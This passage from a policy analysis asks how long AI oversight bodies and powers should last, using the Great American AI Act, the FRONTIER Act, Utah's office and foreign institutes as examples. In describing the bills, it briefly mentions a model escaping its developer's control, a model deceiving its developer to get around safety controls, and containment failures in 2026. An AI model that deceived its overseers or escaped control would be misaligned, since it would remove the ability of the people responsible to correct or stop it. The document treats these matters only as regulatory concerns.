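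The other three sections lapse "unless Congress acts to reauthorize" them. The CAISI section omits that phrase, but this makes little practical difference because Congress can extend or revive any section by passing another law.

Other parts of the draft would last much longer. Its protections for whistleblowers at AI companies have no end date, and it would extend the law on sharing information about cyber threats until 2035. But the whistleblower protections apply to people who report violations of federal AI law, so they would cover less once the reporting and audit rules lapsed.

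Suppose Congress had enacted the draft on 1 January 2027. The main deadlines would have been as follows.

| Date | What would happen |
|---|---|
| 2 March 2027 | Deadline for the Commerce Department to establish CAISI under the new law |
| Early June 2027 | Deadline for appointing its director |
| 30 June 2027 | Deadline for a confidential system for reporting serious incidents |
| 1 January 2028 | Large developers must have published safety frameworks and hired auditors; CAISI's first recommendations to Congress are due |
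| 30 September 2029 | The last year of authorized funding ends |
| 1 January 2030 | The CAISI section, reporting rules, audits and override of state laws expire |

The main duties on companies would therefore apply for only two of the three years. Large developers would need audits every six months, so there would be time for four rounds before the law expired. Congress would have two annual sets of recommendations before its final year of deliberation, and the first would cover a system that had barely started.

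CAISI's director would write those recommendations, along with a yearly report on the centre's budget, goals and performance measures. A Texas sunset review also begins with a self-evaluation, but independent staff then check it, and the draft provides for no equivalent staff. The decision would also fall to a different president, since Trump's term ends in January 2029. The early months of a new presidency are a poor time for a careful review of a small technical office.

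### What would remain after three years

Expiry would probably not force CAISI to close, because the draft would not stop the commerce secretary from running a testing centre under the general powers the department has used since 2023. A separate clause with no end date would also lift a limit of 15 on certain special appointments of technical experts at NIST. The engineers could keep their jobs if the department still wanted them and had the money.

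Once the section expired, CAISI could no longer license auditors or collect fees under the draft, and its director would lose a guaranteed place in White House discussions of AI policy. The section also exempts information that companies give CAISI from public disclosure and bars any government from using that information to regulate the activity it describes. These protections would expire too. Other laws protect trade secrets, but a company in the third year might still hesitate to share sensitive test results without knowing which rules would govern them the following year.

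A general federal law preserves fines that companies incur while a temporary statute is in force, unless the statute provides otherwise. A developer could therefore still be penalized in the fourth year, after these rules expire, for hiding a serious incident in the second. The rules would not apply to a developer that hid an incident in the fourth year.

The effect on auditors would begin much earlier. A new auditing firm would have to recruit specialists, show that it was independent of the AI industry and obtain a licence, all to serve a handful of large developers for about two years. Some firms would probably decide against it. Congress might then conclude from the shortage that private auditing does not work, even though the end date had helped to cause the shortage. Gersen described this problem with temporary laws whose results depend on how companies behave.

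### Permanence and compromise

Obernolte has said he wants to make CAISI's work permanent. In an op-ed released with the draft, he and Trahan wrote that AI policy "can only be built to last if it's written by both parties", according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Support from both parties would improve a law's chance of renewal but wouldn't guarantee it. The chemical-security programme lapsed in 2023 despite nearly unanimous support in the House.

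Cato's greatest concern about the draft is that most of its governance structure would wind down after three years. Cato argues that companies need a predictable system and that this one would depend on "volatile political winds". The complaint carries some weight because libertarians usually like sunset clauses. It is strongest for CAISI's research and testing, which the government will need for as long as companies keep releasing new models.

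The complaint is weaker when applied to the audits. Cato itself worries that a government licensing scheme for auditors could lead to capture, and nobody yet knows whether six-monthly audits by private firms will find anything useful. A fixed date would make Congress reconsider the scheme, though the draft does little to ensure a careful review.

The sponsors' summary does not explain the sunset, but the most plausible reason for it is the override of state laws. AI companies want one national set of rules, while many state officials and safety advocates do not want to trade laws such as California's SB 53 for a weaker federal one. A three-year limit makes that trade less risky for them, because states could normally resume enforcing their suspended laws once the override ended.

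It also gives both sides something to lose if Congress does nothing. Companies would face state rules again, and supporters of federal oversight would lose the audits and incident reports. This is better than putting an end date on the oversight alone, which would give companies a reason to stall until it expired. But the bargain does not require CAISI to expire, because states would be no worse off if it kept testing models after the states had recovered their powers.

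### Emergency orders in the July bill

In July, Obernolte and Trahan turned part of the draft into a formal bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists it as H.R. 9925, with five original cosponsors. As introduced, the bill would move CAISI's main duties to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security. It sets no end date for this post or for the override of state laws, but it puts short time limits on the strongest power it grants.

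Under the bill, the secretary of commerce could order a company to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must come about in certain ways, which include help with a biological weapon and the model's escape from its developer's control.

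On a preliminary judgment, the secretary can issue a provisional order lasting at most 45 days. After a fuller written finding, the secretary can replace it with a final order lasting 90 days. The secretary can renew a final order as often as necessary, for up to 90 days at a time, but each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at the time.

Suppose the secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March. The company has until 11 March to ask for a hearing. If it asks on the last day, the secretary must decide by 10 April, and the provisional order lapses on 15 April. That leaves five days to issue a final order. A final order issued on 12 April lapses on 11 July unless the secretary renews it.

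These dates matter more than ordinary deadlines because no court could block a provisional order before a final order was issued, except on constitutional grounds. For up to 45 days, a company's main protections would be the hearing and the time limit. The company could then challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington. The secretary would also have to cancel an order early if the danger had passed, and notify Congress within three days of issuing or renewing one.

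The limits make it harder for a secretary to use one alarming test to keep a disfavoured company's model off the market indefinitely. They also avoid the main weakness of a sunset clause in Congress, which is that a senator can end a law by delaying the vote to renew it. One official can renew an order with a written finding.

Missing a deadline could have serious consequences, though. The secretary can issue a final order only while a provisional one is in force, and can't issue a second provisional order against the same activity unless the facts are materially different. If officials forgot to renew the order in the example by 11 July, they could not start again, even if the model was just as dangerous. The bill also makes this process the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A short grace period, or a right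 to reissue an order that lapsed by mistake, would remove the problem without giving the secretary much more power.

The bill would also require the Government Accountability Office to report to Congress every year, with no end date, on the market for private auditors, including how many had licences and whether they were truly independent of AI companies. The reports could supply some of the evidence that lawmakers expect from a sunset review, but they would not cover the under secretary's own performance, and Congress could ignore them.

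### The proposals of late 2026

By early December 2026, three newer proposals had overtaken the July bill. Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act, which would require a company to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy outlined the SAFE AI Act in November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), then released a discussion draft.

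Hashim and colleagues compared the three and described no end date for any of them. But a summary can leave out a sunset clause, as Trahan's did in June, so the texts may still contain one. They also report that, in a clear change from the summer, none of the three would override stronger state laws. If sponsors included the June sunset in exchange for overriding stronger state laws, they have less reason to include one now.

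The SAFE AI Act would change CAISI the most, turning an office that began with voluntary agreements into one of the most powerful regulators in Washington. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used or released them. CAISI could require a company to limit how fast its models' capabilities grew and to keep a specified level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would let it ban fully automated AI research.

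Most of these powers would begin only after 18 months, although the commerce secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model. Hashim and colleagues consider the delay the draft's biggest problem. If the sponsors accepted a three-year sunset to win more votes, the delay would leave most of the law in force for only 18 months, and Congress would have to start work on renewal almost as soon as the rules took effect.

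An older Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would create a testing programme with a longer limit of seven years, after which it would end unless Congress renewed it. The Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced the bill in September 2025. The Department of Energy would house the programme, and developers of advanced models would have to take part before releasing them. Those that refused could be fined at least $1 million a day.

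The Hawley-Blumenthal bill also gives the programme a purpose that suits a temporary body. Within about a year, the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight based on the test results, and then update the plan every year. A temporary commission would do similar work, but here the people writing the plan would have tested the models themselves. Seven years would give them time to compare several generations of models and would not leave the whole decision to one president. However, the first plan would rest on very few tests, and if Congress waited for better evidence, it could easily put off the decision until the seventh year.

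None of these bills is law. Any still pending in early January 2027 will have to start again in a House with a Democratic majority.

### The Super Intelligence Force

While Congress debated, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026 and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of it, the Washington Examiner reported that month. Congress has passed no law to establish the force, so it depends on the president's authority and its member agencies' existing powers, and Trump or a successor could close it without a vote in Congress.

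The force has already set a deadline of 31 December for frontier developers to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. The June draft would have given developers a year from enactment to do much the same, with licensed auditors and fines of up to $1 million a day. Congress has not backed the force with a comparable scheme. Companies may comply anyway, partly because the export control directive in June showed what the government could do to a model it considered dangerous.

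The advantage of this approach is speed. The force asked for auditors within three months of its creation, while Congress has spent years on bills to give CAISI a statutory basis. But companies and the public have little assurance about what will happen next. An auditor hired for the December deadline could lose the work if the president changed course in the spring.

The force may also face an end date that few people would notice. In 1944 Senator Richard Russell persuaded Congress to limit spending by agencies that presidents had created on their own. Under the current version of that law, an agency that has existed for more than a year generally cannot spend money unless Congress has specifically appropriated it or authorized its use. The force would reach that one-year mark in October 2027. The limit might not apply if the force is only a committee of officials whose own agencies pay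 them. If it does apply, Congress could end the force's independent spending by doing nothing, though officials could move much of the work to an agency with its own budget.

### Utah's repeal date

Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in May 2024, with a repeal date a year later. In 2025 the legislature moved that date to 1 July 2027.

The office runs what the act calls a learning laboratory. It picks a subject, studies it with companies and outside experts, and recommends legislation. When a company wants to try a new product, the office can also sign an agreement with it that reduces the penalties or relaxes the rules for a limited period while the office observes the results. One early agreement was with ElizaChat, a company developing a mental health chatbot for teenagers.

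The office made mental health chatbots its first subject, and in March 2025, when it was less than a year old, the legislature passed a law on them. The law requires these chatbots to disclose that they are not human and restricts the sale of users' health information. Utah thus got a useful result well before the office's short term was due to end, but the subject was narrow and did not require a team to test frontier models.

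Renewal is also much easier in Utah than in Congress, so a three-year sunset would be far riskier in a federal law than in a Utah one. Utah's legislature meets for only 45 days each winter but usually passes more than 500 bills, and one party holds large majorities in both chambers. Lawmakers can decide whether to extend the July 2027 sunset in the regular session that begins in January.

Utah's experience doesn't show that the repeal date made the office work harder. The legislature extended the office within a year of its opening, before it had much of a record to judge and while many of the people who created it were still in power. A vote after several years and a change of leadership would be a better test.

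### Offices inside the European and British governments

The European Commission established the European AI Office by decision in January 2024, within its digital policy department. The decision sets no end date. If it were the office's only legal basis, the office would resemble CAISI, because the Commission could reorganise it with another decision.

The difference is the AI Act, which the EU adopted later that year. The act makes the Commission responsible for supervising general-purpose AI models through the AI Office. From August 2026 the Commission can demand information from companies, evaluate their models and impose fines. The Commission could rename or divide the office, but only new EU legislation could remove its duty to supervise these models.

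The act also requires the Commission to evaluate the office by August 2028, including whether it has enough powers and staff and whether to strengthen it. The office doesn't close if the evaluation is late or unfavourable. But because the office is part of the Commission, the Commission may be more willing to conclude that the office needs more resources than that it has performed badly.

Britain's AI Security Institute does similar testing but has a much weaker legal basis. It began as a taskforce that ministers announced in April 2023, became the AI Safety Institute that November, and took its current name in February 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has no founding statute, so it tests models largely through agreements with companies.

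Under its founding paper, the institute was meant to last longer than an ordinary taskforce. The government promised to continue the previous level of funding each year until the end of the decade, as long as the institute could show that it still needed the money and won approval in later spending reviews. Later ministers promised a bill that would make it an independent statutory body, and then delayed it.

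The British institute has still offered its staff more continuity than its American counterpart, CAISI. One of the main reasons is probably that Britain's main parties have agreed that the country should have such an institute. The Conservative government that founded it lost power in July 2024, and Labour kept it and continued to invest in it. CAISI also survived a change of party, but it lost its director and went through months of uncertainty about its mission. The lack of a statute has done less damage in Britain so far, but it means that a government opposed to the institute could close it quickly.

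### South Korea and the United Nations

South Korea's parliament passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, and the law took effect in January 2026. It gives a statutory basis to a national AI committee under the president, which coordinates ministries and decides the country's main AI policies. As passed, the act let the committee exist for five years after the law took effect, until January 2031. The act's duties for companies, and the science ministry's power to enforce them, have no such limit.

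This arrangement sets an end date for the part of the system that is easiest to replace. If the National Assembly failed to renew the committee, ministries would lose a forum for settling disagreements, but companies would still have to follow the law. Presidents also tend to reshape such committees. Lee Jae-myung, who took office in June 2025, expanded and renamed this one within a few months, before the statute had taken effect.

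At the United Nations, a temporary commission led to a lasting body. In October 2023 the secretary-general appointed an advisory group on AI, which published its final report in September 2024 and recommended an international scientific panel. The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members summarise research on AI's opportunities and risks in a yearly report, which must be relevant to policy but not prescriptive.

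The resolution that created the UN's scientific panel on AI sets no end date for it, but members serve three-year terms. The General Assembly appointed the first members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against, and will have to appoint the next group in early 2029. No country has a veto in the General Assembly, so one opponent could not block the appointments. A large contributor could still hinder the panel's work by withholding money or discouraging its own scientists from taking part.

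## Choosing a lifetime for each task of AI oversight

Many of these bodies and bills put several tasks under one end date, or under none. The Great American AI Act, for example, would have set a single end date for CAISI's statutory authority to test models, license auditors and advise Congress. But some of these tasks go out of date faster than others, and interrupting some does more harm than interrupting others.

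| Task | Lifetime that fits best | What should end or change on a schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Advice on a single question | Temporary commission | The commission itself, after a short follow-up period |
| Testing models | Permanent agency | Test methods and some staff appointments |
| Investigating incidents | Permanent agency, separate from the regulator | Nothing; each serious incident starts an investigation |
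| Writing rules | Self-revising body | Thresholds, and experimental duties such as private audits |
| Emergency powers | Permanent power | Each order, within weeks or months |

### What expiry gains and what it risks

An end date can make lawmakers fix an outdated mandate, but it can also leave a gap in oversight. The following illustration uses invented numbers.

Suppose an office needs renewal every three years, and each renewal passes on time with probability 0.8. The chance that three in a row pass on time is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51, so the office has about an even chance of reaching its tenth year without a gap.

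Now suppose the office's mandate is outdated when a renewal falls due. Expiry is better than having no end date if

f × W × S > (1 − p) × g × L

The left side is the expected gain, where f is the chance that renewal brings a real revision, W is the years of outdated operation the revision avoids, and S is the yearly loss from an outdated mandate. The right side is the expected loss, where p is the chance of timely renewal, g is the length of a lapse in years, and L is the yearly loss from having no body instead of the outdated one.

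| | Reliable legislature | Unreliable legislature |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of real revision (f) | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Outdated years avoided (W) | 3 | 3 |
| Chance of timely renewal (p) | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Length of a lapse in years (g) | 0.75 | 2 |
| Expected gain | 0.9 × S | 0.9 × S |
| Expected loss | 0.15 × L | 1.0 × L |

With the reliable legislature, expiry is the better choice unless L is more than six times S, but with the unreliable one it is the worse choice even if L only equals S. Congress has let the law on sharing cyber threats lapse briefly more than once, and the chemical-security programme lapse for at least two years.

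People disagree most about f. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions, Great American AI Act* (2026) defends the three-year limit on overriding state laws as a way of "forcing Congress to remain engaged". Kysar doubts that sunset clauses tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. If she is right and f is only 0.05, the expected gain falls to 0.15 × S, and expiry is the worse choice even with the reliable legislature whenever L exceeds S.

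The formula also leaves out some costs. Renewals fall due even when a mandate is working well, and expiry then has no benefit. If the mandate is outdated only half the time, the break-even point for the reliable legislature falls from six times S to three times S. Staff may also leave before the deadline, even if the renewal later passes. If the office loses a quarter of its value during the last six months of each term, the loss at every renewal rises by 0.125 × L, and the break-even point falls to about 1.6 times S.

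This analysis also omits arguments for and against expiry. Companies can use a renewal to weaken a good mandate, which is a reason to avoid expiry. But the fear of closure may make staff work harder, and a permanent body might never get the revision it needs.

### Advice on a question that needs one answer

A temporary commission suits a question that lawmakers need answered once. A recent Virginia law, for example, places no requirements on AI companies but tells state officials to study whether private firms could feasibly verify the companies' safety work and what effect this would have, according to DLA Piper. Once such a study is complete, L is close to zero because closing the group interrupts no continuing work. A year or two of funded follow-up would help get the proposals adopted.

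Many questions about AI need new answers as the technology changes. Nabil (2025) points out that the rise of AI chatbots would have been hard to predict even five years earlier, in *Developing a Flexible, Innovation-Focused U.S. Approach to AI Governance*, a submission to the White House for a taxpayers' think tank. He prefers a British proposal for a central team that would continuously monitor risks and advise the government on which to tackle first.

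This objection holds for technical advice. A rough test is whether a report would still be useful in five years if nobody updated it. The Belmont Report's principles for research on human subjects pass easily, but a list of the most dangerous things AI models can do would fail. Lawmakers who need advice that goes out of date this quickly should pay for a standing office.

### Testing models

A testing office should have no end date, mainly because it takes so long to build. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that it takes years to recruit scarce experts and set up secure ways to test models and share information. The loss-of-expertise argument also has some force here, since experienced testers could easily find other work during a lapse.

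A permanent office can hire some of its staff for fixed terms. SCSP compared several ways to staff an AI regulator. Permanent employees build up the government's own capacity and have fewer conflicts of interest, but they cost more and may lose touch with industry. Fellows on rotation from universities and companies bring current skills, but companies may hesitate to show their models to a competitor's former employee. A testing office could employ permanent staff to keep the records and handle the most sensitive models, alongside fellows on fixed terms.

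Funding may matter more than the end date, because a permanent statute would do little for an office that could not afford to test each new model. The June draft would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI, whose appropriation was $15 million when Trahan's office wrote its explanation of the draft. Bullock (2026) puts the British institute's funding at ten times that of its American counterpart.

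Bullock also raises the best libertarian objection to his own proposal. He writes that building up a government's capacity to regulate can look like giving it a tool and promising that it won't imagine problems to use it on. He can't rule out abuse, but he expects companies to prefer a competent regulator if the public suddenly demands action. The export control directive that led Anthropic to suspend two models in June 2026 supports his case. The government already had the power to intervene, and a stronger testing office might have helped it decide more carefully whether to use it.

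AI progress could also stall, making the office unnecessary. Winter and Bullock accept that most of their measures would then be redundant, but they argue that the stakes are so high that a measure would be worth its cost even if it had a 95 percent chance of being useless. That argument could justify almost any spending, and it assumes that a useless programme does no harm. A testing office can be justified without it, because $100 million a year is little for the federal government and Congress could cut the budget later.

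### Investigating incidents

A serious incident can happen at any point in the legislative calendar, so investigators should already be in place. After the containment failures of summer 2026, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI said that voluntary reports from companies had proved insufficient. He called for mandatory reports, the power to investigate serious incidents, and a clear government response plan before the next one.

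Recent bills have shortened the proposed deadline for companies to report incidents. The June draft allowed 15 days for most serious incidents, but the July bill allows 72 hours, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the FRONTIER Act. Three of the bill's four reporting triggers require no harm: unauthorized access to a model's weights, a company losing control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls. This would let investigators study near misses, as the transportation board does in aviation.

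A fast report is useful only if somebody is there to act on it. If two serious incidents happened in a typical year, a nine-month lapse in oversight would cover one or two of them on average. By the time investigators started work after the lapse, the company might have changed the model, deleted the logs or lost the engineers who understood what had happened.

Tama's finding that commissions do better after a crisis is a reason to prefer temporary investigators. A new panel may also be freer to criticise the regulator, as the Three Mile Island commission did. A government can have both a permanent body to secure the evidence and establish the technical cause of each incident, and a temporary commission for the occasional disaster that raises wider questions about the government's own role.

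### Writing rules

A body that writes AI rules should have no end date and a duty to revise those rules, because fixed definitions can quickly become outdated. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model whose base version had apparently cost less than $6 million in its final training run. Winter and Bullock point out that the legislature would have needed a new bill to change the figure, whereas an agency could have updated it much faster.

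LawAI told a California working group that updating may be the most important part of an AI policy. But a duty to revise helps only with the parts of a law that the agency may change. The EU AI Act lets officials adjust much of the definition of a model with systemic risk, but they can't change the Act's focus on models rather than on the companies that make them. Winter and Bullock say this focus has already caused confusion about when a modified model counts as a new one.

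An early rule can also lock in a mistaken view of the technology, even if a body has the power to revise the rule. Winter and Bullock give the example of a 1992 US law on home audio recording, which personal computers made mostly obsolete almost at once. They add that regulatory systems are harder to change than people expect. Nabil warns Congress against listing high-risk uses of AI in a statute, because the list would reflect the technology of the day.

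Some advocates want much stronger rules from the start. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes an independent agency with permanent authority from Congress and funding from industry fees. Commissioners from both parties would serve staggered terms, although since *Trump v. Slaughter* the president could probably dismiss them at will. A board of experts would set the thresholds for licences and could order a company to shut down a dangerous model. ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, argues that the risk of human extinction justifies such strong rules.

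The proposal would revise its thresholds but also forbid certain kinds of AI, including systems that improve or develop other AI systems. Read literally, this would ban something companies already do. Winter and Bullock note that engineers at some leading companies say current models write a large majority of the code for the next ones. People who fear lock-in see this as showing the danger of writing such a rule early. ControlAI could reply that a regulator should stop this very practice before it becomes harder to reverse.

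Neither side's argument requires the institution to expire. Winter and Bullock want governments to build lasting capacity, and even Nabil wants Congress to give its AI principles a statutory basis. They disagree with ControlAI about how much a regulator should forbid before there is much evidence. The right amount depends on how soon catastrophic harm might happen and whether a mistake could be reversed, and the history of older agencies can't settle either point.

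For less drastic rules, lawmakers can limit the risk of lock-in by giving the agency no end date but setting one for duties that are effectively experiments.

### How much evidence three years can produce

Regular audits by private firms are one such experiment. The Cato Institute explains that under the June draft, audits would have started a year after the bill became law and continued every six months.

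| Months after enactment | What happens |
|---|---|
| 12 | First round of audits |
| 18 | Second round |
| 24 | Third round begins; lawmakers draft a renewal bill |
| 30 | Fourth round |
| 36 | The duty to have audits expires |

A renewal bill drafted in month 24 could use at most three rounds of audits, and the third would have barely started. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier companies, so lawmakers would have about ten finished audits, or fifteen if the third round were very quick.

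Ten audits could show whether firms can do the work and whether companies cooperate, but they would provide much less evidence about whether audits prevent disasters. Suppose that without effective audits, each of the five companies has a 10 percent chance of a serious accident in any year. Even if the audits were useless, there would be a 59 percent chance of no accident between months 12 and 24, and supporters could easily mistake that for evidence that the audits worked.

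With a seven-year limit, lawmakers could start drafting in month 72, after as many as eleven rounds of audits. If the audits were useless, the chance of five quiet years would be only about 7 percent, so a clean record would be much stronger evidence that they worked. But companies would have to put up with a bad scheme for longer, and the oldest audits would concern models that hardly anyone still used.

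Better measures would help with either limit. Auditors could count the serious faults they find and the number that companies fix, since faults should be far more common than disasters. Frazier cites a proposal by Joseph Aldy of Harvard that agencies publishing a major rule should explain how they will reassess it later. For the audits, that would mean choosing the measures before the first round, when nobody knows which ones would make the scheme look good.

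The June draft would also have let the CAISI director order extra audits. These would help investigate a suspicious company but could mislead lawmakers about the typical one.

### Emergency powers

The power to stop a dangerous model should be permanent, but each order to stop one should expire quickly. Frazier thinks an automatic end date often suits emergency laws, partly because lawmakers and the public accept a drastic measure more readily if they know when it will end.

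Short limits are cheap here because one official could renew an order under the July bill, so p would be close to one.

Several proposals would allow models to be blocked, but they differ over who should decide. In *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan (2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators wanted the government to have this power. The July bill would give it to the secretary of commerce. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act* (2026), the secretary would have to justify an order at a hearing if the company asked for one, and report to Congress twice a year on the use of the power.

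In October Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating a draft bill that would leave the decision to a judge in Washington. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026), the judge could halt a model only if it posed an imminent risk of harm on the scale that the July bill specifies. A judge would be harder for a president to pressure, but a court hearing could take too long in an emergency. Anthropic would be subject to such orders, so it has an interest in making them hard to obtain.

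The main weakness of short orders is that officials can keep renewing them. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in 1979, and presidents were still renewing it more than forty years later. Under the July bill, a provisional order, a final order and two renewals could last a total of 315 days. Lawmakers could let the secretary act alone for that long and then require a judge's approval for any further renewal. This would be safer than requiring a vote in Congress, because a judge has to rule on the request, whereas Congress could let an order expire just by not voting.

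### Combining lifetimes in one law

The simplest combination is a permanent staff with some powers that expire. If a power lapses, the engineers, records and equipment remain, and lawmakers can restore the power without rebuilding the office. But staff who can't demand information soon have little to work with, as the chemical-security lapse showed. Powers to collect information should therefore also be permanent, while powers to impose costly or experimental duties could expire.

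Winter and Bullock favour information powers partly because they are cheap. Their example is a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed and the government later abandoned. They say it would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. That understates the work, since companies would have had to report safety test results and the measures protecting their models' weights, but the rule would still have cost them far less than a licensing system.

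Staggered end dates stop one missed deadline from ending all of an office's powers. Suppose an office has three powers and each renewal bill has an 80 percent chance of passing on time. If one bill renews all three, there is a 20 percent chance that they all lapse. With three separate bills that pass or fail independently, the chance that all three lapse falls to 0.8 percent, but the chance that at least one lapses rises to 49 percent. Staggering therefore suits powers that work separately. It would be a poor choice for reporting and investigation, since losing either makes the other much less useful.

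Lawmakers can also let existing rules survive when the body's authority lapses. Companies would still have to protect dangerous models, and the law would keep their confidential test results private. This lowers L, but it also weakens the threat that Jones and Quandt think sunset laws depend on. Another problem for AI is that nobody could update the surviving rules. Keeping the rules in force for only a year or so would protect the public during a short lapse and still give Congress a reason to act.

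Reviews can start after an event as well as on a set date. A law could require the regulator to review its rules within 60 days of a serious incident, or when a model first passes a test such as carrying out a complex cyberattack without help. Winter and Bullock suggest similar triggers for the rules themselves.

The hard part is deciding whether the event has happened. A company might avoid running the test, and a government that disliked regulation might refuse to accept the result. Someone other than the officials who would have to act on the decision should therefore make it, perhaps an independent scientific panel. A yearly review would catch anything the triggers missed. The law should also let the regulator combine reviews, because several incidents in one month, as in the summer of 2026, could otherwise leave its staff with little time for anything else.

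### Powers that wait for staff

A sunrise clause delays a power until the body is ready to use it. This matters for a rule that every frontier model must pass a government test before release. The Institute for Security and Technology explains that such a rule is only as strong as CAISI's capacity, so the agency would need enough people and tools to keep up with every release. An understaffed office would have to delay safe models or approve dangerous ones after a superficial check.

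The EU instead set a fixed date for enforcement to begin. Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. This gave companies time to adjust and officials time to prepare. When the enforcement date arrived, the unit responsible had 36 people, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. That may be enough to supervise a handful of companies, but the powers would have begun on the same date even if the unit had half as many staff.

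A staffing condition would avoid this, but it would need a backstop date so that a hostile government couldn't stall, and that date could arrive before the office was ready. The best compromise is probably to delay only the powers that need many staff. From the first day, the office could receive incident reports and the secretary could issue emergency orders. Routine tests before release would wait until the office had enough engineers.

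The same approach could work for private audits. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that because there are so few frontier companies, government assessments might be faster and more independent than those from a new industry of private assessors. A law could have CAISI's staff assess the first models, then allow private firms to take over some of the work once at least three had qualified for a licence.
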